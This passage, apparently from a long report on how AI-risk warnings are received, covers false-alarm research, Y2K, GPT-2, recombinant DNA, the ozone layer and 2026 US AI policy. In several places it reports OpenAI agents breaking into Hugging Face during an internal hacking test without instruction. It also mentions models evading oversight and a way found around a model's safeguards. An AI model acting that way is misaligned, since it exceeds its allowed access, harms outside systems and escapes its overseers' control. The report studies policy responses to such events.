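A University of Washington experiment helps explain the disagreement. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. PreventionWeb called the results the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings, while Lim and colleagues cite them as evidence against a false-alarm effect. Both descriptions have some basis, because many false alarms made participants less willing to follow the advice, but cutting the number slightly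 made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing helped more. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) notes that people also give practical reasons for staying put, such as the cost of travel and the fear of looters.

The reason for a false alarm seems to matter too. In Carnation, Washington, which lies below a dam, the flood siren has gone off by mistake many times. One resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, because "I just don't trust it anymore". A forecaster who saw rotation in a storm can explain why a warning was reasonable even though no tornado formed, but a siren malfunction gives people no reason to think the next alarm will be better. According to Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better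 systems* (2026), research generally finds that people keep responding as long as they understand the basis for a warning. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) also recommends openness, but adds that people act less over time on hazards with many false alarms.

Issuing fewer warnings can also damage trust. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters had raised their threshold for a warning, which reduced false alarms but meant missing more tornadoes. Simmons saw merit in the change. But a 2015 study by Joseph Ripberger and colleagues found that missed tornadoes, like false alarms, damage trust in forecasters.

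This applies only loosely to AI. People get many tornado warnings and find out within the hour whether each one was right, and following one means spending a few minutes in the basement. Warnings about superintelligence concern a single event years away, and the precautions could cost billions. They also come from dozens of people with different views. If one of these people names a date and is wrong, the public may hold it against all the others.

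### Why a justified warning usually looks wrong

Suppose a precaution costs $1 and prevents a $100 loss. It is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 1%, because the expected saving then exceeds the cost. A forecaster who sees a 2% chance should therefore give a warning. Over 100 such warnings, the precautions would cost $100 and prevent about two losses, worth $200, so people who always followed the advice would save about $100 overall. But about 98 of the warnings would be false alarms, and anyone who saw only one or two warnings would probably conclude that the forecaster was an alarmist.

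*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* recommends asking, when nothing happens, what the probability was and whether it justified the precautions. This is good advice, but it also gives an excuse to people who warn about everything. If someone says "2%" every year, a single quiet year can't prove them wrong, even if the true chance is zero.

Across ten studies with 5,342 participants, *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found that people were reluctant to warn of unlikely but large-scale risks. They expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasting society's resources if nothing happened. The reluctance appeared among AI researchers, legal experts and local policymakers as well as ordinary Americans and Chinese. It was stronger when a person would be alone in speaking up and when the risk was speculative. Both conditions often apply to AI, so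 the public may hear fewer warnings than experts privately think justified.

Caviola and colleagues suggest letting experts warn anonymously. That would remove the fear of blame but make the warnings harder to judge, because nobody could look up the same person's earlier statements. An official panel might avoid this problem by collecting experts' forecasts in confidence and later publishing each member's accuracy under a number instead of a name.

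### How little a quiet decade reveals

It might seem that people could simply wait and see which forecasters were right. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 10%, which is roughly Hubinger's figure, and another puts it at 1%. You start by thinking each equally likely to be right. Ten years then pass without a catastrophe. The first forecaster gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%, so your confidence in the first should now be

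0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.48.

It has fallen from 50% to about 48%. At this rate, it would take about 230 years without a catastrophe to reach 10%.

A bolder forecast loses more. The table repeats the calculation for forecasters who gave higher figures, each compared with the one who said 1%.

| Forecast chance of catastrophe within ten years | Confidence in the forecaster after ten quiet years |
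|---|---|
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 90% | 9% |

People who say that AI will almost certainly kill everyone by a given date risk their reputations, while those who say there is a 10% chance risk very little. If everyone is still alive after that date, that won't show the 10% forecast was wrong, but hardly anyone will be able to tell if 10% was far too high. A correct forecast of extinction would earn no credit, because nobody would be left to give it.

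You can solve this problem by judging forecasters on nearer predictions that people can check. You learn far more from one year of these predictions than from a decade of waiting for the end of the world. Suppose the first forecaster also says there is a 70% chance that AI agents will cause at least a billion dollars of damage next year, and the second says 20%. If it happens, your confidence in the first forecaster should rise from 50% to 78%. If it doesn't, it should fall to 27%.

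Amodei's botnet forecast is close to what is needed, because it looks only six to twelve months ahead. But he gave no probability, so if it hasn't happened by the end of September 2027, he can fairly reply that he only said it could. Near-term predictions can also show only so much, because someone may be right about how fast AI will improve and wrong about whether it will act against people. The predictions that matter most are therefore those on which the argument for catastrophe depends, such as whether models still try to evade oversight after the best available safety training.

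### The preparedness paradox and the Year 2000 problem

A warning can also look false because people acted on it, which is known as the preparedness paradox. When prevention succeeds, the harm doesn't happen, so the danger looks imaginary and the money spent looks wasted. Jonas predicted that people would mock those whose warnings had worked, and there was much mockery of this kind over the Year 2000 computer problem.

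Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Banks, power companies and governments spent years finding and repairing the affected software. Estimates of the worldwide cost ran from about $300 billion to $600 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the warnings had been a false alarm.

Some critics of the Y2K repairs had better evidence than the uneventful night. The Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small firms that had done little to prepare also had little trouble. He thought that waiting and repairing whatever broke would have been cheaper for most systems. Defenders of the repairs reply that the countries that spent least also relied least on computers and benefited from software that suppliers elsewhere had already corrected.

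The Y2K faults that slipped through show that the danger was real. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages and gave 154 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. A fault on the ground stopped American spy satellites from supplying usable information for a time. Repairs probably prevented many more failures like these, but some of the later spending achieved very little. Nobody can say how much difference the repairs made, because nobody ran the same systems without them.

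Programmers knew how to fix the Y2K bug, and by late 1999 most governments were confident that no disaster would follow. The public heard this later, so people remember a prediction of catastrophe that the best-informed had already dropped. AI has no agreed fix, and the argument afterwards would be harder to settle. If governments slow AI down and nothing terrible happens, some people will say the slowdown worked and others will say it was pointless. The best way to prepare for that argument is to keep a record of what the precautions caught. A programmer who found a fault in a bank's software before 2000 could show sceptics exactly what it would have done.

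### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution often say that history is full of false alarms. The European Environment Agency tested this claim in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second volume of its study of how governments respond to hazards. The first volume, published in 2001, had looked mainly at warnings that governments ignored for too long, such as those about asbestos, so the second added a chapter on false alarms.

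Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, drew on a review of 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They counted a case as a false positive only if the authorities had acted against a risk and later evidence showed that the action had been unnecessary. Only four of the 88 passed:

- **Swine flu.** The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people in 1976 against a pandemic that never came, and some of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder.
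- **Saccharin.** The sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, by a mechanism that later research found does not apply to people.
- **Food irradiation.** Governments restricted the use of radiation to preserve food.
- **Southern corn leaf blight.** After the disease ruined much of the American maize crop in 1970, the authorities prepared for a second epidemic that did not arrive.

In many of the other 84 cases, the risk turned out to be real or scientists were still arguing about it. In others, the authorities had never regulated the supposed danger. Hansen and Tickner concluded that the fear of false alarms is misplaced and no reason to avoid precautions.

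The review's evidence is weaker than "four out of 88" suggests. The review did not count unsettled cases as false alarms, and since it is very hard to prove that something is harmless, some cases may never be settled. It also left out scares that led to no regulation. That makes sense for measuring how often governments regulate by mistake, but those scares can still lead the public to ignore later warnings. The 88 cases also can't show what share of all warnings are false, because they came from critics' lists of complaints and not from a count of every warning. The agency also favours precaution, as the title of its report suggests. The review does show that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable.

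### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. It published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. News outlets ran headlines saying the model was too dangerous to release.

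OpenAI published larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two computer scientists who had recently studied at Brown University released their own copy of the full model and said anyone could make one for about $50,000 of computing. In November OpenAI released its own full model and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

People still cite OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 as proof that AI companies raise false alarms. The warning was mostly wrong about GPT-2 itself, which wrote too poorly to be of much use to propagandists, but it was more accurate about language models in general, since spammers and propagandists adopted later, more capable ones. It is also a strange example to use against warnings of extinction, because OpenAI never said GPT-2 could cause extinction.

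OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 in 2019 gave researchers some months to study misuse, but it may have made later warnings less believable. Dario Amodei helped lead OpenAI's research at the time, and seven years later his own company, Anthropic, held back Claude Mythos Preview. Anyone who remembered GPT-2 had a reason to doubt him. Outside tests of Mythos were a much better way to check the company's claims than arguing about GPT-2, which is another reason for companies to allow such tests early.

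### Grey goo

The American engineer Eric Drexler withdrew much of his warning about self-copying machines. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If one machine copied itself in 1,000 seconds, and every copy did the same, their number would double 36 times in ten hours, to about 68 billion. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they didn't run out of raw materials first. Drexler also discussed the danger that escaped machines would consume all living things, a scenario that became known as "grey goo".

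The phrase "grey goo" spread much further than Eric Drexler's ideas about manufacturing. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought it to a large new audience in *Wired* in 2000. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley, who thought Drexler's machines were impossible, accused him in 2003 of scaring children. Many nanotechnology researchers distanced themselves from the idea.

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that factories working at the scale of molecules would not need machines that could copy themselves and survive in the wild. They thought an accident was very unlikely, because such a machine would be hard to design and of little use to a manufacturer. They still worried that someone might build one deliberately, or use the technology to make weapons. Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

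Drexler was right to correct himself when his argument changed, but the correction got much less attention than the warning. The vivid name was part of the problem because it made one unlikely accident stand for everything that might go wrong with nanotechnology. Even so, the grey goo warning doesn't seem to have stopped people from taking other warnings seriously. The same year, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering said grey goo was not a concern for the foreseeable future, but recommended precautions against tiny manufactured particles that people might breathe in.

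### If the dates pass

The best-known public warnings of 2023 are hard to prove wrong. Neither the extinction statement nor the letter asking for a six-month pause gave a date for the dangers it described. Hinton said that AI might be cleverer than people in 5 to 20 years, so his estimate can't be proved wrong before 2043. But many people who work on AI safety expect the decisive years to come soon, and some have begun to discuss what to say if that expectation turns out to be wrong.

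*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post written in mid-2025, proposes that the community pause and reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in 2025. The post compares talk of AI risk to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever without getting any higher. It predicts that in 2028 people will say AGI is taking a little longer than they thought but is still just around the corner. It also suggests that fear may have worn people out and made some of them behave badly.

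The first reply objected that most people with short timelines expect AGI between about 2032 and 2037. A quiet 2028 would not surprise them, so it would make no sense for them to change strategy because of it. Under the post's test, people should rethink their strategy if things keep seeming dire "in basically the same increasing way as always", but things would also seem increasingly dire if the danger really was growing. By autumn 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, growing danger was at least as good an explanation as a community frightening itself.

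People can keep moving a predicted date in good faith. If an event has about a 7% chance of happening each year, there is an even chance that it will happen within ten years. If a year passes without it, there is still an even chance that it will happen in the next ten. Someone could honestly say "about ten years away" for decades, but only if the yearly risk stays the same. People who say the risk rises as AI improves should expect the date to get closer, and should explain why if it doesn't.

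Publishing a forecast for several dates would make this easier to check. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2033. If 2028 ends without it and they have learned nothing else, their estimate for the end of 2033 should fall to 30 / 80, or 37.5%. If they still say 50%, they must have learned something that made AGI by then seem more likely, and they should be able to say what it was.

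Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, thinks such updates rarely matter. In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), she writes that the risk has been too high and too close for at least two years, and that she would campaign for a pause on any plausible timeline. The cost-loss calculation partly supports her, since a precaution worth taking at any risk above 1% is worth taking whether the risk is 10% or 5%. But the burden of an indefinite pause grows every year, and at some point a series of missed dates should count against continuing it.

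Bouchard (2025), in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, hopes that a crash in AI investment will lead to self-examination in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. A crash would slow AI down, because investors pay for the computers, but it would be poor evidence that AI is harmless. The crash of 2000 ruined many internet companies, but the internet still changed the world.

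The road-salt experiment suggests that stating a probability can make people more willing to act on a warning, at least when they hear many warnings. Some campaigners worry that probabilities will instead weaken their message, since politicians respond to urgency and not to hedging. If the date passes without the event, someone who said "20% by 2028" can honestly say they thought it probably wouldn't happen by then, while someone who said "we have until 2028" will have to explain why anyone should believe the next date.

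## Have early warnings led governments and researchers to prepare?

In the summer of 1974, a group of biologists and a group of chemists published warnings within a month of each other, the first about genetic engineering and the second about the ozone layer. Neither group had a remedy to offer. American officials issued safety rules for genetic engineering less than two years later, but governments took thirteen years to agree on a treaty on the ozone layer. People who want governments to prepare for AI often cite both cases.

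### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and infected people. Berg couldn't rule out harm, so he postponed the experiment.

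On 26 July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*. They asked researchers everywhere not to give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or DNA from animal viruses until someone had assessed the risks. They admitted that they were judging a potential danger with little data. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of this research, to appoint an advisory committee, and the NIH did so in October.

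About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to let most experiments resume, with stricter precautions for those judged riskier. For the riskier experiments, they wanted bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, which nobody had yet made. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, spent more than a year weakening a strain of *E. coli*. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, and researchers who broke them could lose their grants. It approved Curtiss's strain later that year.

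The warning led to a remedy in about two years, as people who favour naming dangers early would hope. It is less clear whether the remedy was needed, since further experiments found no unusual danger and the NIH began to relax its rules in 1978. James Watson came to regret signing the letter.

### The ozone layer

On 28 June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. They argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation:

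Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

CFC producers disputed the theory that their products damaged the ozone layer, but a National Academy of Sciences review supported it in 1976, and the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. This change was fairly easy because pumps and other gases worked just as well. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder, and many other countries did little to restrict the chemicals.

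In May 1985 three British scientists reported that the springtime ozone above their Antarctic station was about a third thinner than in earlier decades. The next year DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support international limits. It had good reason to expect a market for its substitutes if everyone had to stop using CFCs. On 16 September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to give up CFCs almost entirely.

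Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, denied that the ozone hole led to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, because nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused the hole and the delegates worked from forecasts of a gradual loss of ozone around the world. Still, the hole had been in the news for two years, and it probably had some effect on the politicians who gave the delegates their instructions. The American ban on CFCs in spray cans is a clearer example of a government acting on a theory alone.

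### What AI has and lacks

| What helped | Recombinant DNA | Ozone | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group able to stop | Scientists who shared a main funder | A few large chemical companies | A few leading companies, competing with one another |
| Substitutes | Weakened bacteria | Ready for spray cans, in development for refrigerators | None for superintelligence |
| Measurable damage | None | Thinner ozone from 1985 | Break-ins by AI agents, but nothing close to extinction |
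| An industry that gains from rules | Hardly any industry yet | Makers of substitutes | Auditors, and perhaps the largest AI companies |

Fewer companies can probably build the most advanced AI than there were laboratories that could do Berg's experiment, but the companies have no way to stop together. A biologist who obeyed the 1974 letter lost a few months and could expect rivals to lose the same, and the NIH could later cut off the grants of anyone who cheated. No single funder has that power over AI companies, though governments could try to get it by controlling the supply of chips.

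The lack of a substitute is a bigger problem. Refrigerator buyers didn't care which gas was inside, so DuPont could change the gas and keep its customers. A narrow AI system that designs drugs might replace one use of a superintelligence, but investors are paying for a machine that can do everything, and that generality is a large part of the danger.

### From the extinction statement to the summits

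Britain acted first. In April 2023, five weeks before the extinction statement, Rishi Sunak's government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models. On 7 June, eight days after the statement, Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. He explained his reasons in a speech on 26 October, in which he read out the extinction statement but told people not to lose sleep over the risk. He also said that companies should not be left to assess the safety of their own models, and announced an AI Safety Institute to test them.

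This is a very direct link between a warning and an institution. As prime minister, Sunak quoted the warning as a reason to act before anyone had died or lost control of an AI system. This doesn't show that the statement was the main cause, since the funding came before it, ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, and Sunak also wanted Britain to lead the field.

At the November summit at Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The United States set up its own institute. In May 2024, governments meeting in Seoul agreed to link their institutes in a network, and sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies.

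Political enthusiasm for these early preparations then faded, though the preparations themselves lasted better. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. At the next summit, in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name the same month, and the American institute dropped "Safety" from its name in June. Both institutes survived, and Britain's has since tested some of the most powerful models.

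### State laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in September 2024, but wrote that he agreed with its author that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He asked a group of academics for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report argued that lawmakers can rely on forecasts and models as well as on harm that has already happened. It pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. It also cited tobacco and oil companies, which knew more about the dangers of their products than they told the public.

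Newsom signed SB 53, which followed much of this advice, that September. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar RAISE Act in December, to take effect in January 2027. Illinois later went further and required safety audits, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The firm thinks recent break-ins by AI agents helped prompt the wave of state laws. That may be true of the newest laws, but California and New York acted before the break-ins.

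AI itself, rather than the warnings, may well explain why officials became more supportive of regulation. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, put the same questions to about 500 elected county, town and city officials in spring 2022 and again in May and June 2023. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%. Between the surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and thousands of people called for a pause. The extinction statement came out during the second survey. Hatz and colleagues lean towards ChatGPT as the cause but can't rule out the other events.

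The number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, and state legislators introduced 191, of which 14 became law. Most of the new state laws dealt with matters such as police use of AI, privacy and faked election advertisements. More than half of the local officials said they didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and alarming statements don't give them the information they lack.

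### Does anyone act before the harm?

Many people believe that governments respond only to disasters. The burden of a precaution is certain and immediate, while voters never see the harm it prevents. In the United States, for example, a bill to strengthen drug regulation had been stuck in Congress since 1933 when a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in 1937. In 1938 Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

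A proposal drafted before a disaster can matter as much to reform as the disaster itself. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that reforms pass when a pressing problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. On this view, early warnings are useful even if nobody acts on them at the time, because they lead people to write the proposals. In an April 2026 column for The Progressive, a student called for this kind of preparation, with emergency laws drafted in advance and a legal power to shut down a dangerous system. The student noted that California requires companies to report AI catastrophes within fifteen days but gives no public body the power to stop one.

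Others think a good argument can be enough to make governments prepare. They argue that politicians could wait for proof about most past hazards because they were unlikely to be among the victims, whereas a superintelligence that killed everyone would kill politicians too, and might give no notice. Leaders who understood this, they say, would treat AI like the threat of war. Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939, which Leo Szilard helped to write, is a partly encouraging precedent. By October, Roosevelt had set up a committee on uranium, nearly six years before anyone exploded an atomic bomb. But the American government responded to the danger by building the bomb, which is much less encouraging.

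Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that a disaster would do much to help people prepare. They argue that any disaster people survived to learn from would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, and so would seem to be about a different problem. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say that the danger had always been bad people, and that they had to build a better AI quickly to defend against the next pandemic. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

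Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is Covid-19. Biologists had warned for years about research that makes viruses more dangerous, and about laboratory leaks. Scientists still dispute whether a leak caused the pandemic, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the possibility alone should have been enough to get the riskiest research banned. That research was largely continuing in August 2025, though they acknowledge that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. They also recall that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks and which some officials had already wanted to overthrow.

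They conclude that people who want a disaster to lead to good rules need to have persuaded others beforehand. On this view, warnings and incidents work together, because earlier warnings help people understand what an incident means. The claim is hard to test, since good rules after an incident can be credited to the warnings and bad rules can be explained by saying there were too few.

### Before and after the Hugging Face break-in

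In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. Nobody had told them to attack it. If governments respond only to harm, the federal government should have done little in the three months before the break-in and much more in the three months after.

| Date in 2026 | Federal action | Could the government enforce it? |
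|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump asks developers to let the government examine powerful models before release | No |
| 12 June | Commerce Department puts export controls on two Anthropic models, and lifts them on 30 June | Yes |
| **July** | **OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face** | |
| 23 July | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Only if it passes |
| August | White House completes a framework for testing models | No |
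| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign an accord on safety | No |
| 30 September | Official confirms a Federal Trade Commission investigation of AI companies | Yes, under existing law |
| 4 October | Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force | No |

The most forceful action, the export controls on Anthropic, came before the break-in. They covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with extra safeguards for public use, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government acted after Amazon found what officials considered a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic called the method simple and said other companies' models had similar weaknesses. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, called the controls the US government's most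 significant intervention so far in an AI company's operations.

The executive order of 2 June was milder, but Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, saw it as a sharp change of direction. It asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. To justify the order, Trump wrote in its text, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that advanced AI makes the country stronger but raises new national security considerations. Nearly all of the text after that is about hacking. He also ruled out using the order to create compulsory licences.

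Officials seem to have taken these measures more because they had seen what Mythos could do than because of a catastrophe or a warning of extinction. A demonstration of this kind falls somewhere between a warning and an incident, because it shows that a harm is possible without causing it. Similarly, the Antarctic measurements of 1985 showed the loss of ozone when few people had yet suffered from it.

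The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order didn't define the models it covered or provide new money, and that developers could decline to take part. The White House completed the testing framework in August but hadn't published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

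After the break-in, Congress moved quickly at first. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill is close to what the student had asked for in April.

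But the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that it applies to systems that companies offer to others, and only to incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents were using an unreleased model, and the attack began inside a test. The bill's drafters knew about the break-in and still seem to have written the bill for a different kind of incident, which is a small version of what Yudkowsky and Soares feared. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, has a bill number only eight higher, but its sponsors developed it from a draft they published in June, so the break-in can't have been its origin.

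By mid-September, no law had passed in response to the break-in or the warnings from Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that agreement was hard to reach and that Trump still opposed regulation. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the November elections.

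The White House accord followed on 29 September. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the results. The controls are meant to stop models from hacking or getting into computer systems in unintended ways, and seem to be a response to the summer's break-ins. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, as were the broadly similar promises the companies made to President Biden in 2023.

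Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), another law firm's note, says that pressure from federal agencies grew after the break-ins, citing the Federal Trade Commission's investigation. However, Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Based on timing, a better example is the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials with 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says that the group has told AI companies to report incidents.

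The federal government took more actions after the break-in, but it had already used its strongest power before then, which counts against the view that governments respond only to harm. The arguments made in September got no further in Congress that autumn than the attack had, which suggests that argument alone isn't enough either. Dates can't separate the effects of the attack from those of the arguments, because Amodei cited the attack as one of his reasons for calling for a slower pace.

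### Congress after the elections

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Because the poll question combined AI with data centres, someone angry about electricity bills would have given the same answer as someone afraid of extinction.

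Within a month, more than two dozen House members of both parties had formed a caucus on AI safety. One of its jobs will be to quickly find out why an AI system malfunctioned and advise Congress, which is a sensible lesson to draw from July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on the most advanced AI that were also in circulation by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

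- **The MONITOR Act** would require a licence before a company released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.
- **The revised FRONTIER Act** relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to oversee the work of building them.

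The SAFE draft seems to draw on earlier warnings, particularly Amodei's, which came with a plan. Hubinger had warned about self-improvement, and Amodei had proposed both embedded evaluators and speed limits. Nobody would get the idea of limiting the speed of self-improvement from the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill would be slow to help, though, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

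None of this was law. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate and need 60 votes to end a filibuster, so a bill would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of both houses, or about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that hearings will come long before laws. House Democrats have already asked five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, but the companies can refuse for now.

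WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* found no consensus on which proposals should go into a final bill. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, while other lawmakers would settle for mandatory reporting. Nat Purser, who lobbies for audits of AI companies, said she was more optimistic than a year earlier because the public was paying more attention and states had begun to pass their own laws.

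Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China had better prospects than any of these bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with a customer suspected of supplying such chips to China led both parties to push for tighter controls in the annual defence bill, with support from both parties' leaders in the House. The scandal got Congress moving within weeks, on a subject where members already had several bills ready. But those bills are meant to keep American technology from a rival, and although they might slow Chinese developers down, they would not make American models safer.

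On 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have their board committees meet by then. Outsiders will at least be able to see whether the companies keep these promises.

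### How many people work on the problem

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2022 that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety research. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he put the figure at about 1,100.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Policy and other non-technical work | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

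These are rough estimates made by adding up the staff of individual organisations, and some of the increase may come from better counting. Even so, 1,100 people is a small workforce for a problem that heads of government have compared to pandemics and nuclear war.

The warnings probably did more to create the policy jobs than the technical ones. Hardly anyone had a commercial reason to hire people to work on international agreements on AI, and the number of such jobs grew fastest in the years when the warnings became public and governments began asking for advice. Companies would have hired many of the technical researchers anyway to improve their products. ChatGPT also attracted students and money that earlier warnings had not.

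The clearest case dates from January 2015, when Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, a few months after recommending Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The gift helped pay for 37 projects that year, before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had set out a list of research questions for the field. Musk later put far more money into OpenAI than into these grants.

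## When naming a risk gives false reassurance

A warning about AI can end up reassuring people when it leads to a new institute, research team or published policy. These responses show that somebody took the warning seriously, but people can easily assume that they also bring the danger under control. For example, someone who hears that 1,100 people work full-time on AI safety may worry less about AI, even though none of them has a tested way to control a superintelligence.

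### How a promise comes to sound like a remedy

A danger that has a name, a category and a team in charge of it looks like an ordinary management problem. This can happen without anyone lying. A company may write that it will have safeguards before it builds a certain kind of model, and a busy reader remembers that it already has them.

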